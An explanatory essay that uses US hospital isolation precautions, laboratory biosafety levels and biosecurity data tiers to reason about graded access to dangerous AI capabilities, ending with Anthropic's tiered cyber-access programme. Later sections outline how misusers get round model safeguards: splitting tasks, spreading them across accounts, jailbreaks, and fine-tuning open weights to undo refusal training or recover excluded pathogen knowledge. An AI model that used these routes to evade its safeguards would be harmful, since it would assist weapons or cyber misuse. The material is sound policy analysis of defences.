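# Hospital isolation precautions as a model for graded access to dangerous AI capabilities

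## How do standard and transmission-based precautions work?

Isolation precautions are the steps hospital staff take to keep a patient's infection from spreading to other patients, staff or visitors. US hospitals follow a two-tier scheme from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency. Standard precautions are basic infection-control practices, such as hand washing, that staff use with every patient, whatever the diagnosis. Transmission-based precautions are extra measures, such as a private room or a respirator, that staff add for patients known or suspected to carry particular infections. AI providers face a similar choice about which safeguards to apply to every user and which to apply only to models, requests or users that look dangerous. Whether the hospital scheme is a good guide to that choice depends on its details, most of which were introduced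 to fix problems with earlier versions.

### From seven categories to two tiers

Hospitals separated infectious patients before they adopted precautions on the ward. According to Garner's *Guideline for Isolation Precautions in Hospitals*, which introduced the two tiers of standard and transmission-based precautions in 1996, a hospital handbook of 1877 recommended housing patients with infectious diseases in separate facilities. Infections kept spreading inside them because patients with different diseases lay side by side and staff used few aseptic procedures. From 1910, nurses in multi-bed wards began to use separate gowns, wash their hands in antiseptic after each contact and disinfect whatever the patient had contaminated. These routines let general hospitals take infectious patients. By the late 1960s, most of the special hospitals for infectious diseases had closed and their patients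 were treated in general wards.

In 1970 CDC published a manual to help those hospitals. It sorted diseases into seven categories, mainly by how they spread. Three were called "isolation" (strict, respiratory and protective), and four were called "precautions" (for gut, or enteric, infections, wounds and skin, discharges, and blood). Each category had one fixed set of measures, printed on a colour-coded card that staff put on the patient's door, bed or chart, so nurses didn't have to decide which measures to use. In its *History of Guidelines for Isolation Precautions in Hospitals* (2007), CDC describes this simplicity as a strength and over-isolation as a weakness. Each category had to include enough measures for every disease in it, so patients with less demanding diseases got more than they needed. By the mid-1970s, Garner reports, 93% of US hospitals had adopted the system. Nobody had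 yet tested whether it prevented infections or worked out what it cost.

By 1980 hospitals were seeing drug-resistant bacteria and newly recognised pathogens that fitted none of the seven categories, and the better-staffed hospitals wanted precautions that matched each disease. The 1983 guideline let hospitals choose between two systems or devise their own. Category-specific isolation kept the old approach with a revised list. Disease-specific isolation replaced the cards with a chart that had a row for each disease and check marks showing whether it called for a private room, a mask, a gown or gloves. Under any system, CDC now encouraged staff to judge whether a task was likely to expose them to infective material, and to dress accordingly. The aim, in Garner's words, was to "isolate the infection but not the patient". The chart did away with over-isolation but made mistakes more likely.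 Staff could misapply the row for a disease they rarely saw, and the chart was little use when the diagnosis was late or wrong.

That dependence on diagnosis became the central problem when HIV appeared. Until then, hospitals had isolated patients when they knew of or suspected an infection, but they failed to recognise many patients with bloodborne infections. After reports that staff had caught HIV from needlesticks and from patients' blood on their skin, CDC introduced universal precautions in 1985, under which staff were to treat the blood and certain body fluids of all patients as infectious. Two years later, CDC concluded that hospitals using universal precautions no longer needed a separate isolation category for patients with bloodborne infections, because the precautions already covered them. In 1991 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal workplace regulator,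 included universal precautions in a binding rule.

Universal precautions had a narrow scope. A 1988 update applied them to blood, semen, vaginal secretions and several internal fluids, such as the fluid around the spinal cord, but not to faeces, urine, sputum, nasal secretions or vomit unless these contained visible blood. CDC had good reason to think the excluded substances did not spread HIV or hepatitis B in practice, but they do spread other infections. Garner also notes that some hospitals reduced the protection of patients from one another when they added protection for staff.

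In 1987, after three years of study, infection-control staff in Seattle and San Diego proposed a broader rule called body substance isolation. Staff put on clean gloves before touching any patient's mucous membranes or broken skin, and whenever they expected contact with any moist body substance, including the faeces and sputum that universal precautions had left out. But the system did not adequately cover infections that spread in coughed droplets, on dry skin and surfaces, or through the air over a distance. It also did not require staff to wash their hands after removing gloves unless their hands were visibly dirty, even though gloves can have small holes and hands pick up contamination as the gloves come off.

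By the early 1990s, Garner writes, many hospitals that said they used universal precautions were really using body substance isolation, and vice versa. CDC and its Hospital (later Healthcare) Infection Control Practices Advisory Committee (HICPAC), a panel of outside experts set up in 1991, decided that adjusting any one existing system would not be enough. Their 1996 guideline merged universal precautions and body substance isolation into standard precautions. It also collapsed the old isolation categories and the disease-specific chart into three sets of transmission-based precautions: contact, droplet and airborne. Many patients whose diseases had called for special measures in 1983 now needed only standard precautions. The committee also listed symptoms that should prompt empiric precautions, meaning transmission-based precautions that staff start because of symptoms or risk factors,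 before a test result.

CDC's *2007 Guideline for isolation precautions* (2007) kept this structure and extended it. It gives several reasons for the revision, including the move of care from hospitals into clinics, nursing homes and private homes, and the rise of drug-resistant organisms in all these settings. Outbreaks had also revealed gaps in the first tier. During the 2003 SARS epidemic, a failure to take simple measures with coughing patients, visitors and staff may have helped the virus spread, so CDC added cough etiquette to standard precautions. It also restated the rules for safe injections because of hepatitis B and C outbreaks in outpatient settings.

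The evidence for these precautions is limited, despite their long use. In CDC's *Recommendations for Isolation Precautions in Hospitals*, the second part of the 1996 guideline, HICPAC graded standard precautions and all three transmission-based sets IB, meaning strongly recommended on the basis of expert consensus and suggestive evidence, without definitive studies. CDC's *Review of Scientific Data Regarding Transmission of Infectious Agents in Healthcare Settings* (2007) reports that much of the later evidence came from non-randomised before-and-after comparisons, in which several measures often changed at once.

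### The tier for every patient

Standard precautions apply to blood, to all other body fluids, secretions and excretions except sweat, to broken skin and to mucous membranes. In practice staff must:

- clean their hands after touching any of these or anything soiled with them, immediately after taking off gloves, and between patients;
- wear gloves to touch blood, body fluids, mucous membranes, broken skin or contaminated items, and change them between patients;
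- wear a mask with eye protection, and a gown, for tasks likely to cause splashes or sprays;
- clean shared equipment before the next patient uses it, keep surfaces clean and handle soiled linen without spreading what is on it;
- inject safely, never recap a used needle with both hands, and drop sharp instruments into puncture-resistant containers;
- wear a mask for certain long procedures that puncture the spinal canal;
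- get people with respiratory symptoms, visitors included, to follow cough etiquette;
- give a private room to a patient who contaminates the surroundings or cannot keep up basic hygiene.

Under CDC's *Recommendations for Application of Standard Precautions for the Care of All Patients* (2007), the protective equipment in this list depends on the contact that staff expect during a task, not on the patient's diagnosis. A nurse taking the blood pressure of a patient with HIV, on intact skin, needs clean hands but no gloves. The same nurse needs gloves to draw blood from a healthy athlete, because the precautions are based on the assumption that anyone's blood might be infectious. If either patient later needs suction to clear the airway and the nurse expects spray, the nurse adds a mask, eye protection and a gown.

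The first tier requires staff to use a lot of judgement about the next few minutes of work, but they do not have to guess who is a carrier. A carrier is a person who harbours an organism and can spread it, with or without symptoms.

### Contact, droplet and airborne precautions

Standard precautions, the first tier, don't stop every infection. Bacteria that survive on a dry bed rail can spread when staff wear gloves only for contact with body fluids, and hand washing doesn't stop a virus in the air. For these infections, staff add one or more of the three sets of transmission-based precautions, always in addition to the standard ones. The table follows CDC's *Transmission-Based Precautions* and the fuller 1996 text.

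| Precautions | How the infection spreads | What staff wear | Room | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact | By touch, either directly or by way of hands, equipment and surfaces | Gown and gloves, put on at the door | Single room if available, with its own equipment | *Clostridium difficile*, a gut bacterium that causes diarrhoea |
| Droplet | In droplets from coughing, sneezing or talking, usually over a short distance | Mask, put on at the door | Single room if possible; ordinary ventilation, and the door may stay open | Influenza |
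| Airborne | In fine particles that float, stay infective and drift on air currents | Fitted N95 respirator or better | Airborne infection isolation room, door closed | Tuberculosis |

The most expensive of these precautions is the isolation room for airborne infections. Its air pressure is lower than the corridor's, so air flows in when the door opens and does not carry particles out. The 1996 specification called for 6 to 12 air changes an hour, with the air vented outdoors or passed through a high-efficiency filter. A hospital without such a room masks the patient, shuts the door of an ordinary private room and arranges a transfer. When single rooms run short, two patients with the same organism can usually share, provided neither has another infection that could spread.

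All three sets of precautions confine the patient to the room except for essential trips. They can also restrict who enters. For example, staff who aren't immune to measles should stay out of a measles patient's room if immune colleagues are available. Some diseases require more than one set. CDC recommends both contact and droplet precautions for pneumonia caused by adenovirus, a common respiratory virus. The routes are also less distinct than a table suggests, since researchers dispute how sharply droplet spread differs from airborne spread.

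Contact precautions apply even to carriers who feel well, as long as the hospital knows or suspects that they carry the organism. The second tier differs from the first mainly in that the hospital needs a reason to apply it to a particular patient. Without one, the patient gets standard precautions only. HICPAC accepted in 1996 that hospitals could not identify in advance everyone who needed more. It also listed drawbacks for the patients they do identify. Staff find it harder to give them prompt and frequent care, and solitude can do psychological harm, especially to children.

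### A middle tier in nursing homes

Contact precautions suit a hospital stay of a few days, but they work poorly in nursing homes, because residents live there and may carry a drug-resistant organism for months or years. During that time, a carrier is confined to a room, cannot eat in the dining room, and gets less therapy and fewer visits from staff, who must put on gowns before entering.

The alternative is enhanced barrier precautions, which Katie Passaretti, head of infection prevention at the hospital system Advocate Health, described in *Town Hall 2026* (2026), an August webinar of the Society for Healthcare Epidemiology of America (SHEA). Staff wear a gown and gloves for high-contact care: bathing, dressing, moving the resident between bed and chair, helping with hygiene, changing linen, and tending wounds or devices. They do not wear a gown just to enter the room, and the resident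 can move freely around the building.

Residents qualify if they have a multidrug-resistant organism, a wound, or an indwelling device such as a urinary catheter. Only the organism has to be identified by a test. A wound or device is visible and is enough by itself, and CDC's 2007 review suggests why, since devices let pathogens bypass the body's local defences. This can reasonably be read as a middle tier, because it covers people whom contact precautions would miss for lack of a positive test and restricts each of them much less.

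In 2024 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the federal agency that inspects nursing homes, made the measure part of its existing infection-control requirements. Inspectors now check whether a home has identified the right residents, stocks the equipment and uses it during high-touch care. Passaretti listed practical obstacles: getting staff to wear the gowns, training them, fitting the routine into the working day and putting up signs.

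### A patient with a cough and a fever

Suppose a 60-year-old man comes to an emergency department with an undiagnosed cough and fever. The clerk follows cough etiquette, giving him a mask and seating him away from others, as with anyone who is coughing. The nurse who draws his blood wears gloves. The doctor who swabs his throat expects him to cough, so she wears a mask and eye protection. These are all standard precautions, and staff take them without needing to suspect a particular illness.

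His chest X-ray then shows a cloudy patch in the upper part of one lung. Cough, fever and an upper-lobe shadow in a patient without HIV can be signs of tuberculosis. CDC's *Clinical Syndromes or Conditions Warranting Additional Empiric Precautions*, the 1996 list of warning signs, includes this combination. The 2007 guideline replaced that list with *Clinical Syndromes or Conditions Warranting Empiric Transmission-Based Precautions*. Suspected tuberculosis calls for airborne precautions, so staff move him to an isolation room, close the door and wear N95 respirators when they go in. If he needs a scan elsewhere in the building, he wears a surgical mask on the way.

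A patient isolated for suspected tuberculosis probably does not have it. HICPAC listed organisms to guard against until a test could exclude them, and stated that these were not necessarily the most likely diagnoses. The committee reasoned that the risk of spread may be highest before anyone has made a diagnosis.

If the tests exclude tuberculosis and find influenza, the team replaces airborne precautions with droplet precautions. The man can move to an ordinary single room, which frees the isolation room for another patient, and his nurses switch from respirators to surgical masks. The droplet precautions end when he no longer needs them, possibly before he goes home. Staff wash their hands between patients and wear gloves to draw blood throughout his stay.

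### The guideline in force in late 2026

The 2007 guideline is still in use. In August 2026, Passaretti called it the foundational text on isolation and noted that it was 19 years old. CDC's website menu still listed it as current guidance on 11 September 2026, when the agency updated a related page, *Viral Respiratory Infections* (2026). The guideline is not binding, and its 1996 predecessor openly invited hospitals to adapt its recommendations. The binding rules come from workplace and nursing-home regulators.

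CDC had meant to replace it. According to its blog, the agency asked HICPAC for a revision partly because the scientific view of how respiratory infections spread had changed since 2007. HICPAC's *Isolation Precautions Guideline Workgroup* (2024) also describes a plan for clearer, shorter wording for bedside staff. On 3 November 2023, the committee voted to send CDC a draft of the first of two planned parts. AIHA's *Controversial Infection Control Guidance Sent to CDC for Review* (2023) reported that the draft would be published for 60 days of public comment if CDC accepted it. CDC instead sent back four questions, and HICPAC approved its answers in November 2024.

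Accounts differ on how close the revision was to completion at that point. Passaretti's slides describe the first part as ready for public comment that November, and *The Disbanding of HICPAC*, a commentary in the trade magazine Infection Control Today, says the committee was about to finish. According to CDC's archived status page, however, the workgroup was still updating the draft, and the full committee had not yet voted on releasing it for comment. The CDC page is the more direct record, so the revision was probably further from completion than its supporters remember.

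The government terminated HICPAC in March 2025, after 34 years, and the draft is now halted and archived. Some of the committee's other work may still influence CDC guidance. In November 2024 HICPAC had also approved draft recommendations on staff with respiratory infections, and LeadingAge, an association of non-profit providers of care for older people, expected CDC's 2026 guidance on staff with COVID-19 to follow them.

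On 1 June 2026, SHEA and the Association for Professionals in Infection Control and Epidemiology launched a partial replacement for HICPAC, the Healthcare Infection Prevention Advisory Group. Its chair, Sharon Wright, had co-chaired the HICPAC workgroup on the isolation guideline. The new group belongs to the two professional societies, not the government. Its stated tasks, which do not include rewriting the CDC guideline, are to interpret new evidence, support a rapid response to emerging threats, and help hospitals, clinics and nursing homes keep their practice aligned.

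## What plays the part of the carrier when the hazard is an AI capability?

In a hospital the carrier is a person, usually a patient. AI misuse has no obvious counterpart. Using a chatbot to help with a biological weapon, for example, requires a model that is able to help, a request for that help, and a user who intends harm. Any of these could be treated as the carrier, and each choice leads a provider to different precautions. The best-known comparisons between AI safeguards and infection control start from laboratories instead of hospital wards, so matching the carrier to the model, request or user is an inference that still needs testing.

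### Model, request or user

If the model is the carrier, the dangerous capability is the organism, and the developer's evaluations before release are the diagnostic test. Developers act on the results through capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which they have said stronger safeguards must apply. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the voluntary safety framework of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has one such threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. Once a model crosses it, the extra safeguards apply to the model's users in general, even though most of them are harmless. This reading fits the definition of a carrier best, because a model has the capability even if no one ever uses it, much as a healthy carrier has the organism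 without symptoms.

If the request is the carrier, the provider has to judge what someone might do with the answer. That is hard because much of the relevant knowledge is dual-use, meaning it has both legitimate and harmful uses. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, gives the example of pathogen research, where the knowledge a model needs to help with vaccines could also help someone modify a dangerous pathogen. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, partly by showing them examples. They also run classifiers, automated systems that label requests or outputs and can block them. Standard precautions offer a precedent, because a nurse decides whether to wear gloves based on the task, whatever the patient's diagnosis. Similarly, a question about making a virus spread more easily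 needs a check no matter who asks it, unlike a question about how cold to keep a vaccine.

If the user is the carrier, the signals are the user's identity, location and conduct over time. The Frontier Model Forum describes monitoring that can identify someone who gathers weapons knowledge piece by piece, even when no single prompt triggers a filter. Under trusted access, providers can also loosen restrictions for users whose identity and purpose they have checked. This is a little like hospitals sending staff who are immune to measles into rooms that non-immune staff should avoid.

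The table sets out the three readings. Most of its measures come from the Forum's brief and Anthropic's policies, but the arrangement is an inference. A model's weights are the numerical parameters it learns in training, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model.

| If the carrier is | Signal | Universal safeguard | Targeted restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Tests show that it has reached a capability threshold | Test every new frontier model and protect its weights from theft | Delay or stage the release; add stronger classifiers and security |
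| The request | A classifier scores it as probably dangerous | Train models to refuse; screen all requests and outputs | Block the answer, or send the exchange for closer review |
| The user | Identity, location or a pattern of past requests | Usage rules and abuse monitoring for every account | Suspend the account, or demand proof of identity for some capabilities |

Running a classifier on all traffic, though listed in the universal column, is closer to swabbing every patient on admission than to wearing gloves. A classifier protects only when it identifies the dangerous request, while gloves protect even when nobody has identified the carrier. The nearest AI counterpart to gloves is data filtering, in which developers remove hazardous material before training so that the model has less of it to pass on. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers struggle to find all such material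 without damaging the model's useful knowledge of biology, and a model may still infer what they removed from harmless pieces.

The three readings lead to different decisions in ordinary cases. A virologist who wants to update a vaccine might ask which mutations could let an influenza virus escape existing antibodies. A provider that looks only at the model decides before she logs in, and may close the topic to everyone if the model is past the threshold. A provider that looks only at the request blocks her question, since an attacker could type the same words, but answers her next question, which is about statistics. A provider that looks at the user checks where she works and lets her continue.

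Each approach also has a weakness. Restricting a model burdens all its users because a few might misuse it, request screening can miss a plot that someone has split into innocent-looking questions, and user checks can pass a person with good credentials and bad intentions. Providers therefore combine them. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for the model, classifiers for requests, and exemptions from the classifiers for trusted users.

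### Where the match fails

Microbes can evolve drug resistance, but they don't study a hospital's screening rules or forge a test result. People who want to misuse a model can do the equivalent of both. According to the Frontier Model Forum, they can split a malicious task into harmless-looking steps, spread it across several accounts, hide their location, or write jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards). Anthropic expects its protections to hold but offers no guarantee against "continually adaptive attackers". A classifier's measured accuracy therefore applies only to the kinds of attack tested, and its accuracy may fall as attackers learn, which makes it harder to estimate how many dangerous cases it will catch.

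AI safeguards therefore need a kind of upkeep that gloves do not. Anthropic (2026) describes plans, dating from October 2024, to retrain its classifiers on newly discovered jailbreaks and patch gaps quickly. Some proposals go further and involve deceiving the attacker. In "tar pitting", an experimental technique in the Forum's list, the provider slows a suspect's answers or makes them useless without letting the person know that a safeguard is active. Infection control has no use for such deception, and the danger is that a legitimate researcher flagged by mistake could unknowingly act on a bad answer.

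Hospitals can also correct a mistake after the fact. If a patient on droplet precautions turns out to have tuberculosis, staff move him to an isolation room. But a developer can't recall copies of an open-weight model, one whose parameters people can download and run outside the developer's control. Classifiers usually run alongside the model on the provider's computers, so anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the classifiers. Refusal training is part of the weights, but users can undo it by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on their own data.

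Leaving knowledge out of the original training does not fully solve this. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals and plants. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) report in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* that some of their team fine-tuned Evo 2 on sequences from viruses that infect humans. The model then got better at predicting held-out human-virus sequences and which variants of the COVID-19 virus escape immunity. This falls well short of designing a working pathogen, but it shows that outsiders can partly reverse an omission. With open weights, the developer has to settle the question about the model before release, because it will have little chance to screen requests or check users afterwards.

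The stakes also differ. One missed carrier usually leads to a small number of infections, though it can start an outbreak. Anthropic (2023) wrote the first version of its policy for events on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The 2026 version has a separate threshold for help with novel weapons whose effects could match or exceed those of COVID-19. So a provider can reasonably accept more false alarms for each real case than an infection-control team would. But because catastrophes are rare, the provider has little data to learn from. Hospitals can test a precaution by comparing infections in wards that use it with infections in wards that don't. Providers have to rely on indirect evidence, such as how much effort testers need to break a safeguard, because they can't count the pandemics a classifier has averted.

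An isolated patient may wait longer for a nurse, but he still gets the treatment he came for. A user whose question the classifier blocks may get nothing, and one whose account the provider closes also loses every harmless use of the service. The Frontier Model Forum warns that biological filters may have a high rate of false positives, so over-refusal, the blocking of legitimate requests, is a real risk. A provider that restricts users on suspicion, as hospitals isolate patients, therefore needs some equivalent of continued care, such as blocking only one topic or offering a quick way to verify a user's purpose. The enhanced barrier precautions used in nursing homes are a better model for this than the isolation room.

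Finally, many users want the capability that makes a model dangerous, whereas no patient wants to keep their tuberculosis. Anthropic expected in 2023 that its riskier models would also have more powerful beneficial uses, and it aimed to make them safe to use rather than prohibit them. Removing the capability from the model is the closest equivalent to a cure, but it deprives both vaccine designers and attackers of it.

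### Laboratory biosafety levels

The main alternative to the hospital comparison is the laboratory, where people handle microbes on purpose. US laboratories grade containment by biosafety level (BSL), from BSL-1 for agents that don't make healthy adults ill to BSL-4 for agents that pose a high risk of life-threatening disease, can spread through the air and have no known treatment. *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (2007), the fifth edition of a manual that CDC and the National Institutes of Health first issued in 1984, describes these levels. The choice of level depends on how easily the agent infects people, how severe the disease is, how readily it spreads and what the work involves. The scientist typically starts with a known organism in a labelled tube, while a nurse on a ward knows the patient but not the organism.

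Laboratories have rules for material whose hazards are unknown. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi classes all human-derived material as BSL-2, because nobody can test it for every bloodborne pathogen. The university bases this rule on the federal workplace standard that also made universal precautions binding on hospitals. Boston University's *Biosafety Levels* includes a rule much like empiric precautions. If an agent has a close antigenic relationship to a BSL-4 agent, meaning that the immune system recognizes the two as similar, staff must handle it at BSL-4 until they have enough data to confirm or change the level.

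Biosafety experts have also loosened the link between organism and level. The fourth edition of the World Health Organization's laboratory manual (WHO, 2021) dropped the automatic match between a pathogen's risk group and a biosafety level, and asked each laboratory to assess the whole job instead. For example, people can run a rapid COVID-19 test outside any laboratory, but growing the same virus calls for heightened containment. ABSA's *Summary of Changes to the World Health Organization Laboratory Biosafety Manual* explains that, under the revised scheme, every laboratory meets a set of core requirements and adds heightened or maximum measures where a risk assessment calls for them. This is close to the hospital's two tiers. CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition* also makes risk assessment its core principle, because no single document could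 cover every combination of risks and controls.

### AI Safety Levels

In 2023 Anthropic introduced AI Safety Levels (ASLs), "modeled loosely after" laboratory biosafety levels. ASL-1 was for systems that clearly posed no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. ASL-2 was for the company's models at the time, which showed early signs of dangerous capabilities but were too unreliable to be much use to an attacker. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or could act autonomously at a low level. Each level kept the measures of the one before and added more. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic was the first company to publish such a framework, and 11 others have since adopted similar ones.

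When Anthropic introduced its AI Safety Levels (ASLs), it acknowledged a weakness in modeling them on biosafety levels. The top biosafety levels cover pathogens that exist, but the higher ASLs were for systems nobody had yet built. The company therefore defined only the levels it expected to need soon and promised to define ASL-4 before it first trained an ASL-3 model.

The fixed levels then proved awkward. ASL had labeled both models and safeguards, but in October 2024 Anthropic limited the term to safeguards so that it could match particular measures to particular capabilities. In March 2025 it added that capability thresholds do not naturally fall into discrete levels. It activated the ASL-3 safeguards later that year, but in the July 2026 version of its policy it uses ASLs only to describe protections for existing models. For future capabilities, it found a list of required controls "overly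 rigid" and now specifies what a developer should be able to argue about the remaining risk. CDC had run into a related problem when its fixed cards of 1970 led to over-isolation.

Anthropic acknowledges that the newer approach has a drawback, because developers may differ widely over what counts as a good risk assessment. The card on a patient's door avoided this problem by giving every nurse the same instructions.

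### Biosecurity Data Levels

*Biological data governance in an age of AI*, published in *Science* in early 2026, proposes applying graded controls one step earlier, to the data that biological models learn from. Bloomfield and colleagues give the technical detail in a companion paper. The researchers call the tiers Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs). The name echoes biosafety levels, but they state that there is "no other relationship" between the systems. The tier depends on what an AI model could learn from the data, regardless of the containment level of the experiment that produced them.

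| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Main access control |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | None, though monitoring is optional |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, survive outside a host or escape detection | Accredited identity |
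| BDL-3 | How viruses that infect humans spread, cause disease, or evade immunity and treatment | Approval of the intended use |
| BDL-4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than the natural forms | Screening in advance |

For the top two levels, researchers would work inside a trusted research environment. They would bring their code to the data, and only checked results would leave.

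The scheme would apply only to new data. In a commentary for NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, Jaime Yassif explains that withdrawing data already in public is unlikely to work, and that scientists have yet to generate most of the data future biological models will need. The main worry is specialised models that learn from DNA much as chatbots learn from text. Jassi Pannu, who co-wrote the proposal, told Axios in *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that off-the-shelf versions of ChatGPT and Claude were not the concern. The commentary *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) discusses the data proposal alongside a parallel NTI framework, which grades access to the biological AI tools themselves by each tool's risk.

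Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the data restrictions on any pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak, whereas hospitals add precautions when an outbreak starts. Both policies make sense, because restricting data might delay the search for a vaccine and wearing a gown does not. The drawback of lifting the restrictions is that it opens the data on a dangerous pathogen just when people are producing most of it.

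The boundaries between tiers are the weakest part of the proposal. The proposal assumes that a model needs data closely related to a capability to gain it, especially laboratory measurements of what a virus does. Yet some models already predict viral fitness from genetic sequences alone, and Bloomfield and colleagues accept that they would have to revise the tiers if such models generalise well enough. They also criticise existing research rules for relying on what scientists can "reasonably anticipate", but use nearly the same words to define their own levels. To fix this, they propose an independent board to turn the definitions into objective rules, with deadlines for decisions and a right of appeal.

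### Which decisions each scheme suits

Anthropic's 2023 policy distinguishes containment risks, which come from merely possessing a powerful model that someone might steal, from deployment risks, which come from people using it. Biosafety levels are the better guide to containment because a developer has few models, knows which one it is dealing with, and can test it at length before deciding how to guard the weights or whether to release them. Biosecurity Data Levels suit the decision whether to publish a dataset that nobody can later withdraw. That decision falls mainly to scientists, funders and governments.

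Hospital precautions are a better guide to deployment than biosafety levels. A provider serves many users it doesn't know, most of them harmless, and has to choose which precautions to apply to everyone and how much evidence it needs before adding more. Biosafety levels give little help with that choice because they mostly start from an already identified biological agent.

The division is less clear when tests leave a model's own status in doubt. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that its Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that this was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence. A developer in that position is more like a doctor whose patient has an undiagnosed cough than a scientist with a labelled tube. Empiric precautions and Boston University's rule for close relatives of BSL-4 agents both suggest treating the model as dangerous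 until there is better evidence. A developer considering open weights has the most reason to do so, because hospital-style precautions work only while the provider controls users' access to the model.

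## How do AI companies grade access now?

Anthropic and OpenAI both grade their customers' access to cybersecurity help, because defenders and attackers need many of the same skills. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in some code. The user may want to fix the code or break into a system that runs it. Both companies give ordinary customers models that decline or block most risky cyber work, and set fewer limits for customers who prove who they are and what they do.

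### Fable, Mythos and Project Glasswing

Anthropic sells its Fable models to anyone and keeps its Mythos models for approved customers and its own security product. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), Fable 5.1 and the other general models, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, have conservative safeguards that block most cyber work. Any customer can still ask these models to review code, patch a known flaw or sort through security alerts, but a request to analyse malware or confirm that an attack works may trigger a classifier.

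Anthropic first tried to prevent misuse of Mythos by choosing who could use it. In April 2026 it gave a group of technology and security firms a preview of the unreleased model so that they could strengthen their defences, under a programme called Project Glasswing (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*). SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) put the first group at about 50 and reported that a larger second group, added in June, included power, water, healthcare and communications companies. Anthropic chose this approach over a general release because a release would have required safeguards strong and precise enough to prevent misuse, which it said neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had built.

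Anthropic has since widened access. On 21 August, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, it added Mythos 5 to Claude Security. On 6 October it replaced its Cyber Verification Program, which had a single level of access, with one that has three levels, all of which include Mythos models. A freelance researcher with a consumer subscription can now apply to use a Mythos model. Six months earlier, only about 50 organisations had access to the preview.

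Access now depends more on the safeguards around a model than on which model a customer can buy. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* described Opus 5.5, which is on general sale, as the company's most capable cyber model yet. Approved customers get the same model with fewer blocks.

Some defenders can benefit without such approval. Anthropic (2026) launched a free service in October that regularly scans open-source projects with its strongest models. Since Anthropic runs the scans, a volunteer who maintains a small code library can learn about its flaws without qualifying for direct use of a less restricted model.

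### The three tiers of the Cyber Verification Program

The higher tiers are for people who attack systems with permission. Penetration testers break into a client's system to find its weaknesses, and red teams do the same while imitating a real adversary. The table follows Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* as of early December 2026.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
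|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Individuals and organisations on any paid plan | Organisations only, on Enterprise or API plans | Organisations only, on Enterprise or API plans |
| What it unlocks | Incident response, malware analysis, attack detection, and sorting and confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing and red teaming; writing exploits and offensive tools | Authorised testing of critical infrastructure; research into the most severe techniques |
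| Seats | No default limit, but an individual's approval covers only that person | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Main evidence | Proof of identity, a description of the work, basic account security | Stricter security, background checks and a record of offensive security work | Authority to test such systems, and a list of tasks the Red Team tier doesn't allow |
| Target for review | Two days | Two weeks, but longer at present because of demand | None; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

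For Defense Access, an individual shows a physical passport, driving licence or other government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. It also attests that staff log in with more than a password and that it replaces its API keys (the codes that let software use the model) at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will require phishing-resistant logins and stop accepting long-lived keys.

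The evidence required for Red Team Access depends on the type of applicant. An established testing firm needs one recognised credential in its own name, such as an industry accreditation or a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. A smaller firm without one needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with offensive security certificates, and a recent report, contract or client reference. A company's in-house team has to document the company's security programme, name its leader, show its skills and confirm that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic prefers sources it can check itself, and a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

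Specialized Access, the top tier, depends on need more than status. It is for teams with permission to attack systems used in power grids, aircraft or interbank transfers. A company doesn't qualify just because it runs a power grid, and Anthropic steers most such operators to Defense Access. Members of Project Glasswing move into the top tier without a new review for the models they already use.

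Every tier prohibits mass destruction of data or devices, attacks that knock a service offline, physical damage, extortion, election interference, and any request with a stated malicious purpose. People can evade the last ban by not stating their purpose. Approval for cyber work does not lift the safeguards on biology and other subjects.

In return for fewer blocks, members accept more monitoring. Anthropic keeps members' data to look for misuse, and by default people review what its automated systems flag. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes the programme as such a trade. As an exception, organisations that already have a data-retention exemption for Fable or Mythos can use the programme for internal work without Anthropic keeping their data, and Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations store it in cloud systems they control. The exception weakens the trade somewhat, because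 a provider that keeps no data has less evidence when it looks for patterns across many requests.

Approval doesn't pass from one organisation to the next. A member can use its tier of access on its own code and systems, but needs separate permission for each service it sells. A security firm may get permission for its staff to run Claude on a client's code, provided the client sees only finished work that the staff have reviewed. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products whose users could prompt the less restricted model directly. Without these rules, one approved customer could give thousands of people access to the model without Anthropic ever having checked them.

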